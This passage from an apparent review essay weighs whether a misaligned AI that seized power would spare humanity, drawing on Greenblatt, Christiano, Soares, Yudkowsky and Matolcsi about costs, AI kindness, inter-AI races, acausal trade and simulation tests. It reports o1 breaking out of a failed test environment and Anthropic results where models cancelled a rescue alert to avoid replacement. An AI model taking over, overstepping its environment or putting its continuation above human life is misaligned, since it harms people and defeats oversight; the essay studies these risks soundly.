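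In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gives separate figures for different forms of survival. Keeping people alive in their bodies, perhaps in a shelter on a ruined Earth, would probably delay the AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that this would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI will eventually have. Preserving Earth's environment would take more, but probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or less, depending on how the industrial expansion goes. These are guesses, and he describes the notes as low-effort, but the delay figures agree with Ord's rate, at which a month's delay would lose one sixtieth of a billionth of the resources.

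The estimates also remain fairly low under harsher assumptions. If protecting people delayed an AI by one whole five-year cycle of the kind Armstrong and Sandberg describe, the AI would lose about a billionth of what it could reach. If it instead left the entire Sun to humanity and started again at Proxima Centauri, its probes would take about eight and a half years to get there at half the speed of light. It would then lose less than two billionths, assuming it could build there as quickly as in the Solar System.

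Almost everything an AI would lose by keeping humans alive would come from delay, because the territory it would give up is worth very little to it. The affectable universe contains between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, so an AI that gave humanity the Sun for good would lose at most about one part in 10²¹. It would lose more than ten billion times as much from a month's delay.

Storing people as data without running them would take very little matter. Armstrong and Sandberg give 100 terabytes as a reasonable estimate for the connections in one human brain. They also describe a diamond that records data in two kinds of carbon atom, one gram of which could hold the population of Britain. At that density, eight billion people would fit into about 130 grams. At the density of DNA, a more plausible medium, they would need about seven kilograms. Most of the effort would presumably go into finding and scanning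 everybody before the habitat fails.

### Why a low cost may not be enough

Many people conclude from figures like these that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (MIRI, 2024) argues against a version of this idea common among supporters of faster AI development, which holds that the solar system is so large that even unaligned AIs would have no use for Earth's resources.

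Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the sky. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to keep Earth lit would lose that fraction of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't give it to a stranger for no reason. If he bought a $77 cookie, his wanting it would explain the purchase far more than his wealth would.

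Although the two fractions look similar, Yudkowsky's is a share of the light from one star, while Greenblatt's is a share of everything the AI could ever reach. As a share of all the starlight within reach, Earth's portion is at most around 5 × 10⁻³¹. This does not weaken Yudkowsky's argument, which holds as long as keeping humans alive takes any resources at all.

He also considers whether humans could trade for their sunlight. Under Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, a standard result in economics, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each wants 30 of both, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50 without trade. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it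 works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

The law of comparative advantage assumes that both countries will go on existing, so it does not show that one would gain more by trading with the other than by taking its land. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them, and many were slaughtered. Trade would save humans only if they could use Earth's sunlight to produce more of what an AI values than the AI could produce with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

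The argument works only if the AI wants all the sunlight and wouldn't stop after a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky's evidence that an AI would keep going includes a test of o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into some software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but the software had failed to start. o1 scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the software and made it print the string. Yudkowsky argues that training AI systems on ever harder problems will tend to produce this kind of persistence, and that companies will keep building more capable systems because those systems are more profitable.

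The test is good evidence that the model persists at a task but much weaker evidence that it wants unlimited resources, because the task ended once the model had the string. Yudkowsky also argues that a lazy AI might find that building a successor that isn't lazy takes the least effort. He adds that if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, a little more energy would probably always help with at least one of them. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt allows that AIs might not want rapid industrial growth. But if several AIs hold power, a single one that does want it would be enough to bring it about, unless the others agree with it on limits or stop it by force.

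It helps to separate two quantities. Let *c* be the cost of keeping humans alive, as a fraction of everything the AI could get, and let *w* be the largest fraction it would give up to have them alive. A capable AI that acts on its preferences keeps them if

*w* > *c*

For an indifferent AI, *w* is zero, so Soares and Yudkowsky are right about such an AI however small *c* is. Christiano and Greenblatt have given good reasons to think that *c* is below a billionth or so. If they are right, an AI's preference for living humans could be a billion times weaker than its main aims and still keep them alive. Their estimates of *c* cannot establish that *w* is above zero, because they don't measure what the AI wants. Yudkowsky does not dispute that keeping humans alive would take few resources. He notes that the living bodies of all humans run on about 800 gigawatts, a fraction of the sunlight that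 falls on Earth, so an AI that wanted humans alive would not need a large solar system to sustain them.

He also argues that a low cost makes it possible for an AI to spare humanity but gives it no reason to choose humanity over everything else that costs as little. If Arnault spent his money on random things at $77 each, he would run out before he had bought three billion of them, and there are far more than three billion things he could buy. This argument is persuasive if an AI's minor preferences are effectively drawn at random, but less so if something about how people make AIs points those preferences towards humans.

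### When the cost stops being small

Even an AI that slightly prefers humans to live might let them die if keeping them alive means giving up much more than these calculations suggest. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses there is about a 20% chance that a small motive to keep people alive would not be enough. He suggests this could happen because of impatience, an industrial race between AIs, or an AI's failure to act on its own minor preferences.

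The figures so far assume an AI that values a galaxy just as much whether it gets it now or in a billion years. If it instead values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value it gets by about one part in 1,200, which is 50 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Even at a discount rate of just over a thousandth of a percent a year, a month's delay loses one part in a million, and Greenblatt thinks that an extremely small motive to keep humans alive may not be enough once the loss goes well above that.

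An AI that discounts the future at 1% a year would also care very little about other galaxies, which take millions or billions of years to reach, and would mostly want to build quickly around the Sun. It would lose less than a billionth of its energy by leaving a permanent gap in the finished collectors for sunlight to reach Earth, but slowing its industry to protect Earth would be a large loss. It would therefore have reason to move humans to a shelter or upload them rather than preserve Earth, provided that this slowed it less.

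Greenblatt notes that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. If a takeover is slow, much of what an impatient AI wants will have lost its value by the time it wins. It would also be more willing to accept a deal that humans offer it now. Very impatient AIs should therefore be less common among those that take over than among misaligned AIs in general.

An AI can also have preferences about Earth in particular. Christiano gives the example of AIs that want to turn Earth into a giant data centre. The 20 billion other galaxies would be no substitute for them, and preserving Earth would mean giving up most of what they want, though they could still keep people alive somewhere else.

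Competition between AIs can increase the loss from protecting humans just as sharply. Suppose two AIs of equal size have economies that double every month, and each will end up with resources in proportion to its size when unclaimed territory runs out. If one accepts a month's delay to protect humans, its rival will be twice as large. Its share will fall from a half to a third, so it will lose a third of what it would have had. Even a two-day delay would lose it about 2%. Greenblatt counts a motive as large if it is worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. A motive of that size would be just enough to justify a month's delay for the AI that discounts at 1% a year, but far too small to justify either delay for an AI in this competition.

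In this case the AIs as a whole lose nothing, because one gains what the other gives up. If both accepted the same delay, their shares would stay equal, and each would again lose only one part in 60 billion. The race is therefore dangerous to humans only if the AIs cannot make such an agreement or cannot trust each other to keep it. Christiano thought the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover was conflict between powerful AIs that have to develop fast or seize resources from humans to win. Soares does not particularly expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner would soon have no rival to fall behind.

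An AI might also slightly prefer to keep humans alive but never act on that preference. For someone who earns $100,000 a year, a billionth of their income is a hundredth of a cent. People have countless preferences worth about that much to them, and they act on almost none, because deciding and arranging anything takes more effort than the result is worth. Greenblatt observes that organisations are also very bad at pursuing tiny priorities that differ from the rest of their work. He thinks it plausible but unlikely that an AI would fail in this way, since one running a huge industrial expansion may be better placed to handle small tasks. But it would have to act early, because once its factories had ruined the human habitat, it could save only the people it had already sheltered or scanned.

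## Whether a misaligned AI would care enough to pay that cost

A misaligned AI might care about humans very slightly without anyone having intended it to. If protecting people would take less than a billionth of what the AI could reach, that might be enough to save them. The argument from slight concern goes like this:

1. Keeping humans alive would take only a tiny fraction of an AI's resources.
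2. Training is a messy process, so it produces minds with many weak preferences besides their main aims.
3. At least one of those preferences is probably a concern for humans.
4. An AI with such a concern will spend the tiny fraction, so humans will live.

Soares and Yudkowsky mostly dispute the third step. They doubt that training would produce the right sort of concern, or that it would last once the AI could rethink its goals. Other critics dispute the fourth, because an AI can want humans to live but want an extra galaxy more.

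### Kindness as a by-product

Christiano gave his fullest version of the argument in another exchange with Soares. He uses "kindness" narrowly to mean caring whether the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want, and measures it by the share of resources an agent would spend on it. Humans, for example, have some kindness towards cows. They care a little about what happens to the actual cows, rather than just liking how cows look, which a better-designed cow-shaped object might satisfy. People kill cows when doing so substantially helps them achieve something else, but not for arbitrarily small gains. Christiano thinks humanity would collectively spend much more than a millionth of its resources on the preferences of weak agents, though cows would get only a small part of that.

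He argues that a mind with many loosely related preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one. Suppose an AI has a million preferences of equal weight, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind (all these figures are invented). If the chances are independent:

P(at least one is kind) = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

That preference would carry a millionth of the total weight, which is a thousand times more than a billionth. But if all the preferences came from one source and were kind or unkind together, the chance would be only one in a million. The argument therefore depends heavily on how independent an AI's weak preferences are. The human example is the main evidence that kindness is not extremely rare.

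In Nesov's version, beings can keep their autonomy because they already exist, even if a superintelligence could create better ones. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, he suggests that training on human text, or partly successful attempts at alignment, might give AIs about as much regard for humanity as humans would have for his octopus civilisation. Even if people could design something better to put in the same ocean, they would not want to let the octopuses die out.

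Humans could survive without control across a wide range of AI concern for humanity. If survival takes a billionth of an AI's resources and a real share of power means at least a hundredth, the AI's concern could vary by a factor of ten million without either driving humans extinct or giving them a real share of power. One commenter instead called this outcome a fragile equilibrium, arguing that a slight change in how much AIs value humanity would lead to one of those two results.

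### Whether training would produce it

Humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species, and they have some kindness. Christiano therefore thinks it is strange to be confident that AIs will have a million times less. As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky answers that human kindness depended on many accidents. Human ancestors had to trade favours, could not keep exact track of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. Later, also by accident, people had religions and believed in objective morality. On this view, aliens probably would not have followed the same route, and machine learning is even less likely to. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky might give aliens a 5% chance of being kind and AI systems roughly 0%.

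Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten separate things each made humans a little kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and other minds would probably have some of their own. Kindness would also tend to vary less between kinds of mind if it came from many small influences than if it depended on a single accident. AI systems have some obvious possible causes of kindness, since developers train them to imitate humans and reward them for behaving kindly.

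Christiano argues that any species that builds a powerful AI, kind or not, will want to know whether the AI will kill it. This answers a possible objection that people ask whether AIs will be kind only because humans happen to be kind. That would be a Texas sharpshooter fallacy, like firing at a barn and then painting a target around the bullet hole. Christiano says the objection would be good if people were predicting that AIs will like art, since they ask about art only because humans like it.

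Christiano finds one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly stupid, and might have removed their kindness if it had continued to shape them as they became very intelligent. But developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more capable. He thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training, but he agrees that enough training where it is a disadvantage would eventually remove it.

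*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, responds to the hope that an AI would care slightly about humans. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that picking up a bit of concern for almost anything one hears about is a human quirk, perhaps connected with peer pressure and a tribal past. An AI's training text certainly contains the idea of free people getting what they want, but it also contains the idea of Hell. An AI that absorbed preferences from its reading without any bias towards the ones people speak well of would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven.

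Soares also argues, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that getting an AI to enjoy having humans around is a big alignment problem that nobody knows how to solve. Yudkowsky goes further in the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, saying that making an AI care a tiny bit "is the same problem as getting it to care 100%". He compares it to a programming job that would still require someone to write all of Windows 11. On this view, the hard part is making the AI care about the right thing, and making it care more would be comparatively easy.

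A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that if AIs were likely to respect the preferences of existing beings even slightly, alignment should be fairly easy, because developers would only need to amplify that respect. Greenblatt replied that he thinks AIs are reasonably likely to have this slight respect by default, even if companies put only as much effort into alignment as is commercially useful.

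The comparison with full alignment is a strong objection to anyone who claims to know how to build slight concern into an AI deliberately. It is a weaker objection to Christiano and Greenblatt, who say only that such concern could easily arise by accident. A trace of concern would not make the rest of alignment easy, because developers would still have to find it among the AI's other preferences and make it outweigh the aims that led the AI to seize power, without distorting it.

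### Pets, museum pieces and other substitutes

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares considers the objection that plenty of horses remain even though machines have taken over most of their work. He agrees, and says they remain because some humans enjoy having them. An AI might keep humans for the same reason, but only if it enjoyed having them more than anything else it could make from the same matter.

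The two central points of the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 5* are that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a little. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* applies the first point to an AI that keeps humans because they interest it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI could build other minds to study, and that for almost any set of values the most fascinating minds would not be human. An AI that valued humans as relics of its own history could preserve their brains or store a record of how their atoms were arranged. If something like a human were the most fascinating thing possible, Yudkowsky and Soares expect the outcome to be horrible.

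These replies are good if the AI wants a certain kind of experience or object, since a substitute might provide more of it. They are much weaker if the AI wants particular people to get what those people want. Soares also questions this second kind of preference, which he calls "pseudokindness" because he thinks "kindness" has too many connotations. He doubts that humans themselves have it in the form Christiano describes. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if he could instead spend it on helping them grow into beings that understand friendship.

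Soares also thinks there are many ways to care about what weak agents want, and that few of them would turn out well. For instance, an AI might grant people wishes, which only the most careful would use without ruining themselves. It is also not obvious whether an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences should let the baby grow up. Soares would want the AI to care about something like coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He considers this a small target among all the things an AI could take "what humans want" to mean.

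The supplement gives further examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on free people getting what they want. It might grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity ends when someone wishes for its destruction. It might build a small world that satisfies people's spite as fully as their love, or hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might digitise everyone and leave them alone in a simulated world, where the first to master the system become permanent dictators. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions.

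Most of these futures are bad, but many of them contain living people. Humans survive in the spiteful world and in the one with permanently outdated values, and so do the subjects of the digital dictators if uploads count as alive. The examples are therefore better evidence for the claim that slight concern would not give people a good future than for the claim that everyone would die.

Christiano answered that someone who wants to help a creature will usually notice if it hates the help, and will then try something else. He thinks ordinary respect for what others want, which involves autonomy and self-determination, is enough to rule out anything people would consider as bad as death, without appealing to extrapolated volition. He allowed that some utilitarians might impose such "help" anyway, but he thinks most people would not.

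Soares replied that he was less worried about help that people openly reject than about a series of changes that they accept one at a time. Because people's preferences are not very consistent, they could end up in a situation they would never have chosen at the start. Another participant asked why an AI that feared doing harm in this way would not leave people alone and give them no new powers.

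The discussion moved Soares slightly towards thinking that a random misaligned AI would keep existing humans and warp them, rather than kill them. He said the argument plausibly supported this to a threshold of at least 1 in 1,000. He still mostly expected people to end up dead, though he had not tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure he would go above 90%.

### Whether the concern would survive reflection

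Even an AI that began with the right sort of concern for humans might revise that concern. Yudkowsky and Soares expect its other preferences to interfere. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to alter them first, much as people who preserve nature still alter it to suit their own values.

The two authors illustrate the danger of a single missing value with a thought experiment from a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky. An AI with every human value except a preference for novelty finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. The authors don't consider this outcome plausible, since anyone able to get everything else right could probably also stop the AI in time. But it illustrates why they reject the idea that an AI with some human values would set aside a proportionate share of the universe for humans, since having some of the right values is different from having all of them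 at a low weight.

An AI might also become more impartial as it thinks, and give minds it could create as much weight as existing people. The resources that keep eight billion humans alive in their bodies could support far more minds of a more efficient kind, so an impartial AI might replace humans out of something like benevolence. Christiano considers such impartiality characteristic of utilitarianism and very rare elsewhere.

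Reflection could also remove weak preferences. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought there was about a 50% chance that AIs built on language models would end up effectively maximising their strongest motivation once they could reason about their goals. He suspected that a mind trying to make its goals stable might come to act on one motivation alone instead of balancing several.

None of these outcomes is inevitable. An AI that cares about people getting what they want can also care about letting them change in their own way, and it might protect that concern from later revision. Humans who think hard about ethics sometimes become more impartial, but few conclude that they should kill their neighbours to make room for happier strangers. How an AI would revise its values probably depends on what else it values, and the arguments on both sides rely on guesses about those other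 values.

### A slight preference and a slight share

Even if an AI's concern for living humans survives reflection, the AI might not act on it. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that the argument from slight concern confuses a weak preference with a small budget. If he valued a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, he would not spend 1% of his fruit budget on apples. He would buy only peaches, unless he wanted variety or grew tired of peaches as he ate more of them.

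The difference matters a great deal at the scale of the universe. Suppose an AI can reach 20 billion galaxies, and that protecting humans would delay it by a month and lose it about a quarter of a galaxy. Consider two ways in which it might care slightly about humans (the strengths are invented):

- It values human survival as much as a thousandth of a galaxy, and it values every additional galaxy equally. A quarter of a galaxy is worth 250 times more to it than human survival, so it lets people die.
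- It is willing to spend up to a billionth of its resources on human survival. That is 20 galaxies, or 80 times what it needs to give up, so it protects them.

The first AI would rather have humans alive than dead if nothing else changed, and would truthfully say so if asked. It would protect them if only 20 million galaxies were within reach, because a month's delay would then lose it less than a thousandth of a galaxy. Its concern protects humans less as the number of reachable galaxies grows, because the same delay loses it more.

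Greenblatt answered that he had meant the second sort of caring. An AI with what he calls an extremely small amount of motivation would actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources when it had to choose. He agreed that an AI interested only in the final arrangement of matter would not keep humans, because it would have no reason to favour them over anything else it could make from the same atoms. But people often have other kinds of motives. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, and would not kill aliens to take their resources if leaving them alone required giving up so little.

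The commenter still thought a fixed share of resources was a natural way to describe some human behaviour, but a poor fit for AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn reward. He also offered a simple model in which an AI chooses option *i* with a probability that rises exponentially with its value *v*:

P(*i*) = exp(*v*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*v*ⱼ)

An AI making a single quick choice will sometimes choose an option it values only slightly, but a plan with several steps gives it several chances to change its mind. Suppose it would choose to preserve Earth 1% of the time, and had to make that choice independently at each of five steps. The chance that it completes the plan would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. Real plans might be less fragile, because an AI that has committed itself to one may not reconsider at every step.

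Greenblatt's clarification answers the charge of fallacy, but it makes the third step of the argument harder to establish. The AI needs a motive that constrains how it treats beings who already exist, or a budget that grows with its wealth, beyond some positive feeling about humans. Human behaviour shows that such motives are possible, but not how often training produces them.

### Preferences that kill or remake people

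Christiano accepts that if a very weak preference can save humanity, one can also destroy it. Killing people would gain an AI so few resources that he expects even a tiny preference for or against human survival to matter more than the resources themselves. That preference could be against survival, because an AI may not like humans very much.

A more common worry is that an AI would care about something connected with humans and get rid of humans to serve it. For example, the commenter who raised the peaches suggested that an AI might want to grow Earth's economy, save its ecosystem, cure cancer, maximise obedience to the law, or create plenty of rewarding work for a personal assistant. Companies train AI systems on roughly these kinds of tasks. The commenter asked why we should expect an AI to act on its weak preference for human survival but not on any of these aims.

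Greenblatt included active motives to kill in his notes, though he thinks they are fairly unlikely. He points out that an AI can keep humans alive with few resources while doing something else with Earth. An AI that wanted a beautiful planet and also slightly wanted living humans could move the humans to a shelter and then redesign the planet. He also expects that an AI that picked up such aims from training would, on reflection, usually endorse something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

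Whether a compromise is possible depends on the form of the AI's preference. An AI that wants a trillion law-abiding humans to exist can create them elsewhere and leave the present population alone, but one that wants there to be no lawbreakers has to change or kill the existing ones. An AI that wants to develop a cure for cancer does not need any patients to die, but one that wants nobody to have cancer could get that by killing everybody. The dangerous preferences are those about every human, or about the particular humans now alive. An AI might satisfy them by altering people instead of killing them, but under Greenblatt's rule a drastic change without consent can count as death.

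Even real respect for others may have limits. Another commenter imagined a planet of conscious beings whose conventional morality tells them to build a machine that will turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. They would strongly object to anyone who tried to stop them, and would not accept a large gift of paperclips made elsewhere. The commenter predicted that a significant faction of humanity would demand violent intervention. If so, humans respect what other beings want only when they don't find it too repugnant, and an AI might find some ordinary human practice just as repugnant.

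### What current models value about human lives

Researchers have begun to measure the preferences of language models. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin, Tamirisa and colleagues had models choose which of two outcomes they preferred, using pairs drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions of states of the world. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility to every outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes a model tends to choose. Larger models gave more consistent answers, so a single scale described their choices better.

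The team also estimated exchange rates by varying the number of people saved. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of certain humans. These results somewhat support the premise that training produces preferences nobody intended. They also suggest that a model can place positive value on human lives and still rank them in ways most people would reject.

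The numbers are uncertain. A forced choice doesn't let a model answer that two lives matter equally, so a slight lean can look like a firm ranking. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested similar surveys and found that models' answers changed considerably with question format.

A model may also act differently when it has a task than when it answers a questionnaire. In *Agentic Misalignment*, another 2025 study, Anthropic put models in a simulated company where an executive planned to replace them. In one test, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal oxygen and temperature levels, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. Anthropic described the set-up as extremely contrived, and no real person was in danger. Still, the result is evidence that a model can put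 a goal or its own continued operation above a human life when they conflict.

The most important quantity here is how much weight an AI would give people relative to its other aims once it had far more resources and nobody could stop it. Neither experiment measures this. An AI's choice between saving ten people and saving a hundred does not show whether it would give up a quarter of a galaxy for either group. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI may behave nicely 95% of the time for many reasons, most of which do not imply that it would set anything aside for humans once it had many more options.

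Training methods are changing as well. A language model that has only learned to predict text can imitate people with every degree of kindness found on the Internet, and later training makes some of those patterns more common. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they learned by imitating humans. He expects reinforcement learning to weaken that effect as its influence grows, and he expects the systems that eventually reach superintelligence not to learn by imitation at all. If he is right about those systems, the kindness of current models is poor evidence of how kind they would be. If imitating humans remains central to training, Christiano's and Nesov's reasons for expecting AIs to care slightly about humans will be considerably stronger.

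## Whether anyone else would pay for human survival

An AI with no concern for humans might still keep them alive, or keep records of them, if another party rewarded it for doing so. That party could be an alien civilisation the AI meets as it expands, a distant civilisation it will never meet, or whoever runs the simulation the AI might be living in. Soares argued in 2022 that decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, gives a misaligned AI no reason to hand humanity part of the universe. David Matolcsi replied in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) with a detailed scheme for rewarding such an AI.

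With *c* again as the cost of keeping humans alive, let *r* be the size of the payment, also as a fraction of everything the AI could get, and let *q* be how much sparing humans raises the probability that the AI receives it. An AI that cares only about resources spares them if

*q* × *r* > *c*

If *c* is a month's delay, or one sixtieth of a billionth, a payment worth a millionth of the AI's resources would justify sparing humans even if doing so raised the chance of receiving it by only 1 in 50,000. This is why Christiano and Greenblatt take outside payment seriously. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano wrote that when so little is at stake, even "random decision-theoretic arguments for cooperation are quite strong". But *q* is the chance of payment if the AI spares humans minus the chance if it doesn't, so an alien that would give the AI the same amount either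 way gives it no reason to keep them alive.

### Selling humans to aliens

For ordinary trade, the AI only has to think that it may one day meet a buyer, and to want something the buyer has, such as matter or territory. It doesn't have to reason in any unusual way.

The buyers would be alien civilisations, and Matolcsi argues that the nearest expanding one is probably at least 100 million light-years away, because if they were more common, one would already have taken Earth. Two civilisations that started that far apart and expanded towards each other at nearly the speed of light would meet after about 50 million years. An AI could sustain a human population for that long, but scanning everyone and storing the data in a few kilograms of material would be much easier. Trade with aliens would therefore most likely lead the AI to store human minds, which the buyers might later run as uploads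 or put into new bodies. It could also lead to living captives in an alien zoo, if the buyers insist on an unbroken line of people.

Soares thinks such sales are plausible, and has suggested that friendly aliens might buy the scans and give the revived people a small part of the aliens' territory to live in. He sees this as a rescue by compassionate strangers after humanity had lost everything, not as a trade between humanity and the AI. He also said in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who ask that question usually want to know why the AI wouldn't just leave them alone, and aren't thinking of aliens who might pay to put them in a zoo.

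A commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that general kindness in aliens would not be enough, because they could satisfy it by creating a trillion happy beings of their own. They would have to be sad that humans in particular no longer existed. He put the chance that aliens give an AI a reason to keep humans at 5–10%, counting both aliens the AI might meet and those it never would. If there are very many alien civilisations, a few might care about humans even if the average one does not.

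Soares expects many parties to bid for human minds, but thinks few of them would be friends of humanity. Some buyers might alter people to suit their own ideas of what a creature should be like. He therefore expects a future that depends on such sales to be "weird rather than nice".

Storing scans of people costs so little that almost any buyer could pay for it, but the AI would have to make the scans millions of years before anyone paid. An AI that discounted the future by even 1% a year would not make them.

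### Payment from other branches of history

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. The version that Soares and Matolcsi mostly discuss relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches that no longer affect one another. In this picture, humans keep control of AI in some branches and lose it in others.

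Suppose humans who keep control in one branch predict that a paperclip-making AI has taken over in another. They could turn some of their planets into paperclips, but only if they also predict that the AI spares the humans in its branch. If the AI foresees this, sparing those humans gets it more paperclips in total.

This trade works only if those offering it care about people they will never see and can predict the AI well enough to make what they give depend on what it does. The AI must also be able to predict them, and it must value paperclips in places it can never observe. An AI that cared only about its own reward signal would gain nothing from such a trade. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt grants that it isn't obvious an AI would care about any of this.

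The payers may not want the deal either. Matolcsi accepts that it is a bad one for a total utilitarian, someone who wants as much happiness as possible overall, because the winners give up several planets to save one. He would pay anyway because, like most people, he also doesn't want his friends and their children to die. Greenblatt thinks that nearly everyone with power, including humans in other branches, might prefer to spend their resources on something else. The payment could still be enough if a tiny fraction of them spent a substantial share of their resources, and the payers could be aliens more competent than humans.

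#### How many branches could pay

Soares's main objection is that there may be too few winning branches. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of winning need not believe that humans win in 20% of branches. Similarly, someone could be 20% confident that a sealed jar holds all red marbles rather than all blue ones, without believing that a fifth of the marbles are red. Soares guesses that the outcome is already largely settled, though nobody knows which way. If so, and humans lose in our branch, they also lose in almost every similar one.

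He illustrates this with a humanity that would have needed 75 fair quantum coin tosses to all go its way. The winning branches would have a combined weight of 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 4 × 10²². The reachable universe has roughly that many stars, so the winners could buy the losers about one star by spending everything they had. Soares uses 75 to mark the point where the payers can no longer afford even a star, not to estimate humanity's position.

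The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let *ρ* be the weight of the paying branches divided by the weight of the branches where an AI takes over. If the AI values resources equally wherever they are, the payers must spend at least this fraction of their own resources:

minimum share = *c* / *ρ*

The table applies this to Greenblatt's guess of a trillionth for uploads and to Ord's rate for a delay of a month or a year, both given above. The values of *ρ* in the first two rows are invented.

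| Weight of paying branches to takeover branches | Uploads only | People in bodies, one month's delay | People in bodies, one year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 1 in 250 billion | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 1.25 billion |
| 1 to 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 60,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 to 10 billion | 1% | 17% | Twice what they have |
| 1 to 2⁷⁵ | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

If winning branches are at all common, the winners would need to give up only a trivial share of what they own. If only about 1 in 10 billion branches is a winning one, having the losers uploaded would still take a small share, but keeping them in their bodies would take a large one.

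The third row comes from an argument Greenblatt made in the comments on Matolcsi's post. Suppose the chance of a takeover would be 1 in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. Which child a couple has depends on tiny chance events, so a little quantum randomness 35 years ago could have decided whether somebody equally useful was born. So winning branches that split off since then can hardly be much rarer than 1 in 10 billion. Greenblatt and Matolcsi argued that if Soares thinks they are much rarer, it is hard to see why he works on AI safety.

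Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very probably be enough if they could begin 50 years ago. His best guess was that a humanity already doomed today would need more, though he had not thought about it in detail. He also noted that going further back adds winning branches, but the people in them have less in common with those who died and have many more lost populations to choose from.

I find no way to settle *ρ* from evidence, since nobody can observe the other branches.

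#### What else the payers could buy

Even winners with ample resources might use them for other things. Soares points out that they can have a flourishing civilisation in their own branch without giving any of their matter to a paperclip maker. They would also have to compete with other offers. An AI in another branch might offer to make two planets' worth of paperclips in return for one planet's worth of staples, and the paperclip maker has a limited number of planets to trade.

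He also objected that the winners do not know whether the AI in a losing branch wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi answers that they could divide the payment among different goals in proportion to how often each kind of AI takes over. If a hundred kinds were equally common, each would receive a hundredth of the payment but would also account for only a hundredth of the takeovers, so the exchange rate would be the same as with a single kind.

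Matolcsi wanted to commit now to paying later, because he feared that once he and his friends were safe he would no longer see the point. A commenter doubted that such a promise could bind anyone, since an adult who had promised as a child to spend all his money on comic books would ignore it. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep a promise to spend one hundred-millionth of his money that way. The commenter replied that people today value extra money less as they get richer, but future utilitarians would have a use for every star, so even a hundred-millionth would matter to them.

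Other participants compared the arrangement to insurance. Young civilisations do not know whether they will keep control of their AIs, so all of them might adopt a policy that those who keep control rescue those who lose it. Soares thinks that this policy would take a lot of resources and that the civilisations would tend to fail together. He also suspects that the successful ones would find it simpler to recreate the lost people in simulations. Those people would live on as uploads in another branch, while the humans in the AI's branch died.

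Humanity's part in this would be small. Matolcsi argues that a decision to pay if humans win is evidence that others like them will pay if humans lose, so the decision partly saves the people who make it. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter rescue someone and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The comparison is fair if the payers are distant aliens, but it seems too harsh if they are people who were alive in both branches and made the same decision before the split.

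### An AI that suspects it is in a simulation

Matolcsi thinks it is easier to consider the same bargain as a test that an AI cannot tell from reality. The idea is at least as old as a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson, and it appears under the name "anthropic capture" in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In Matolcsi's version, it works like this:

1. Humans who have kept control of AI simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
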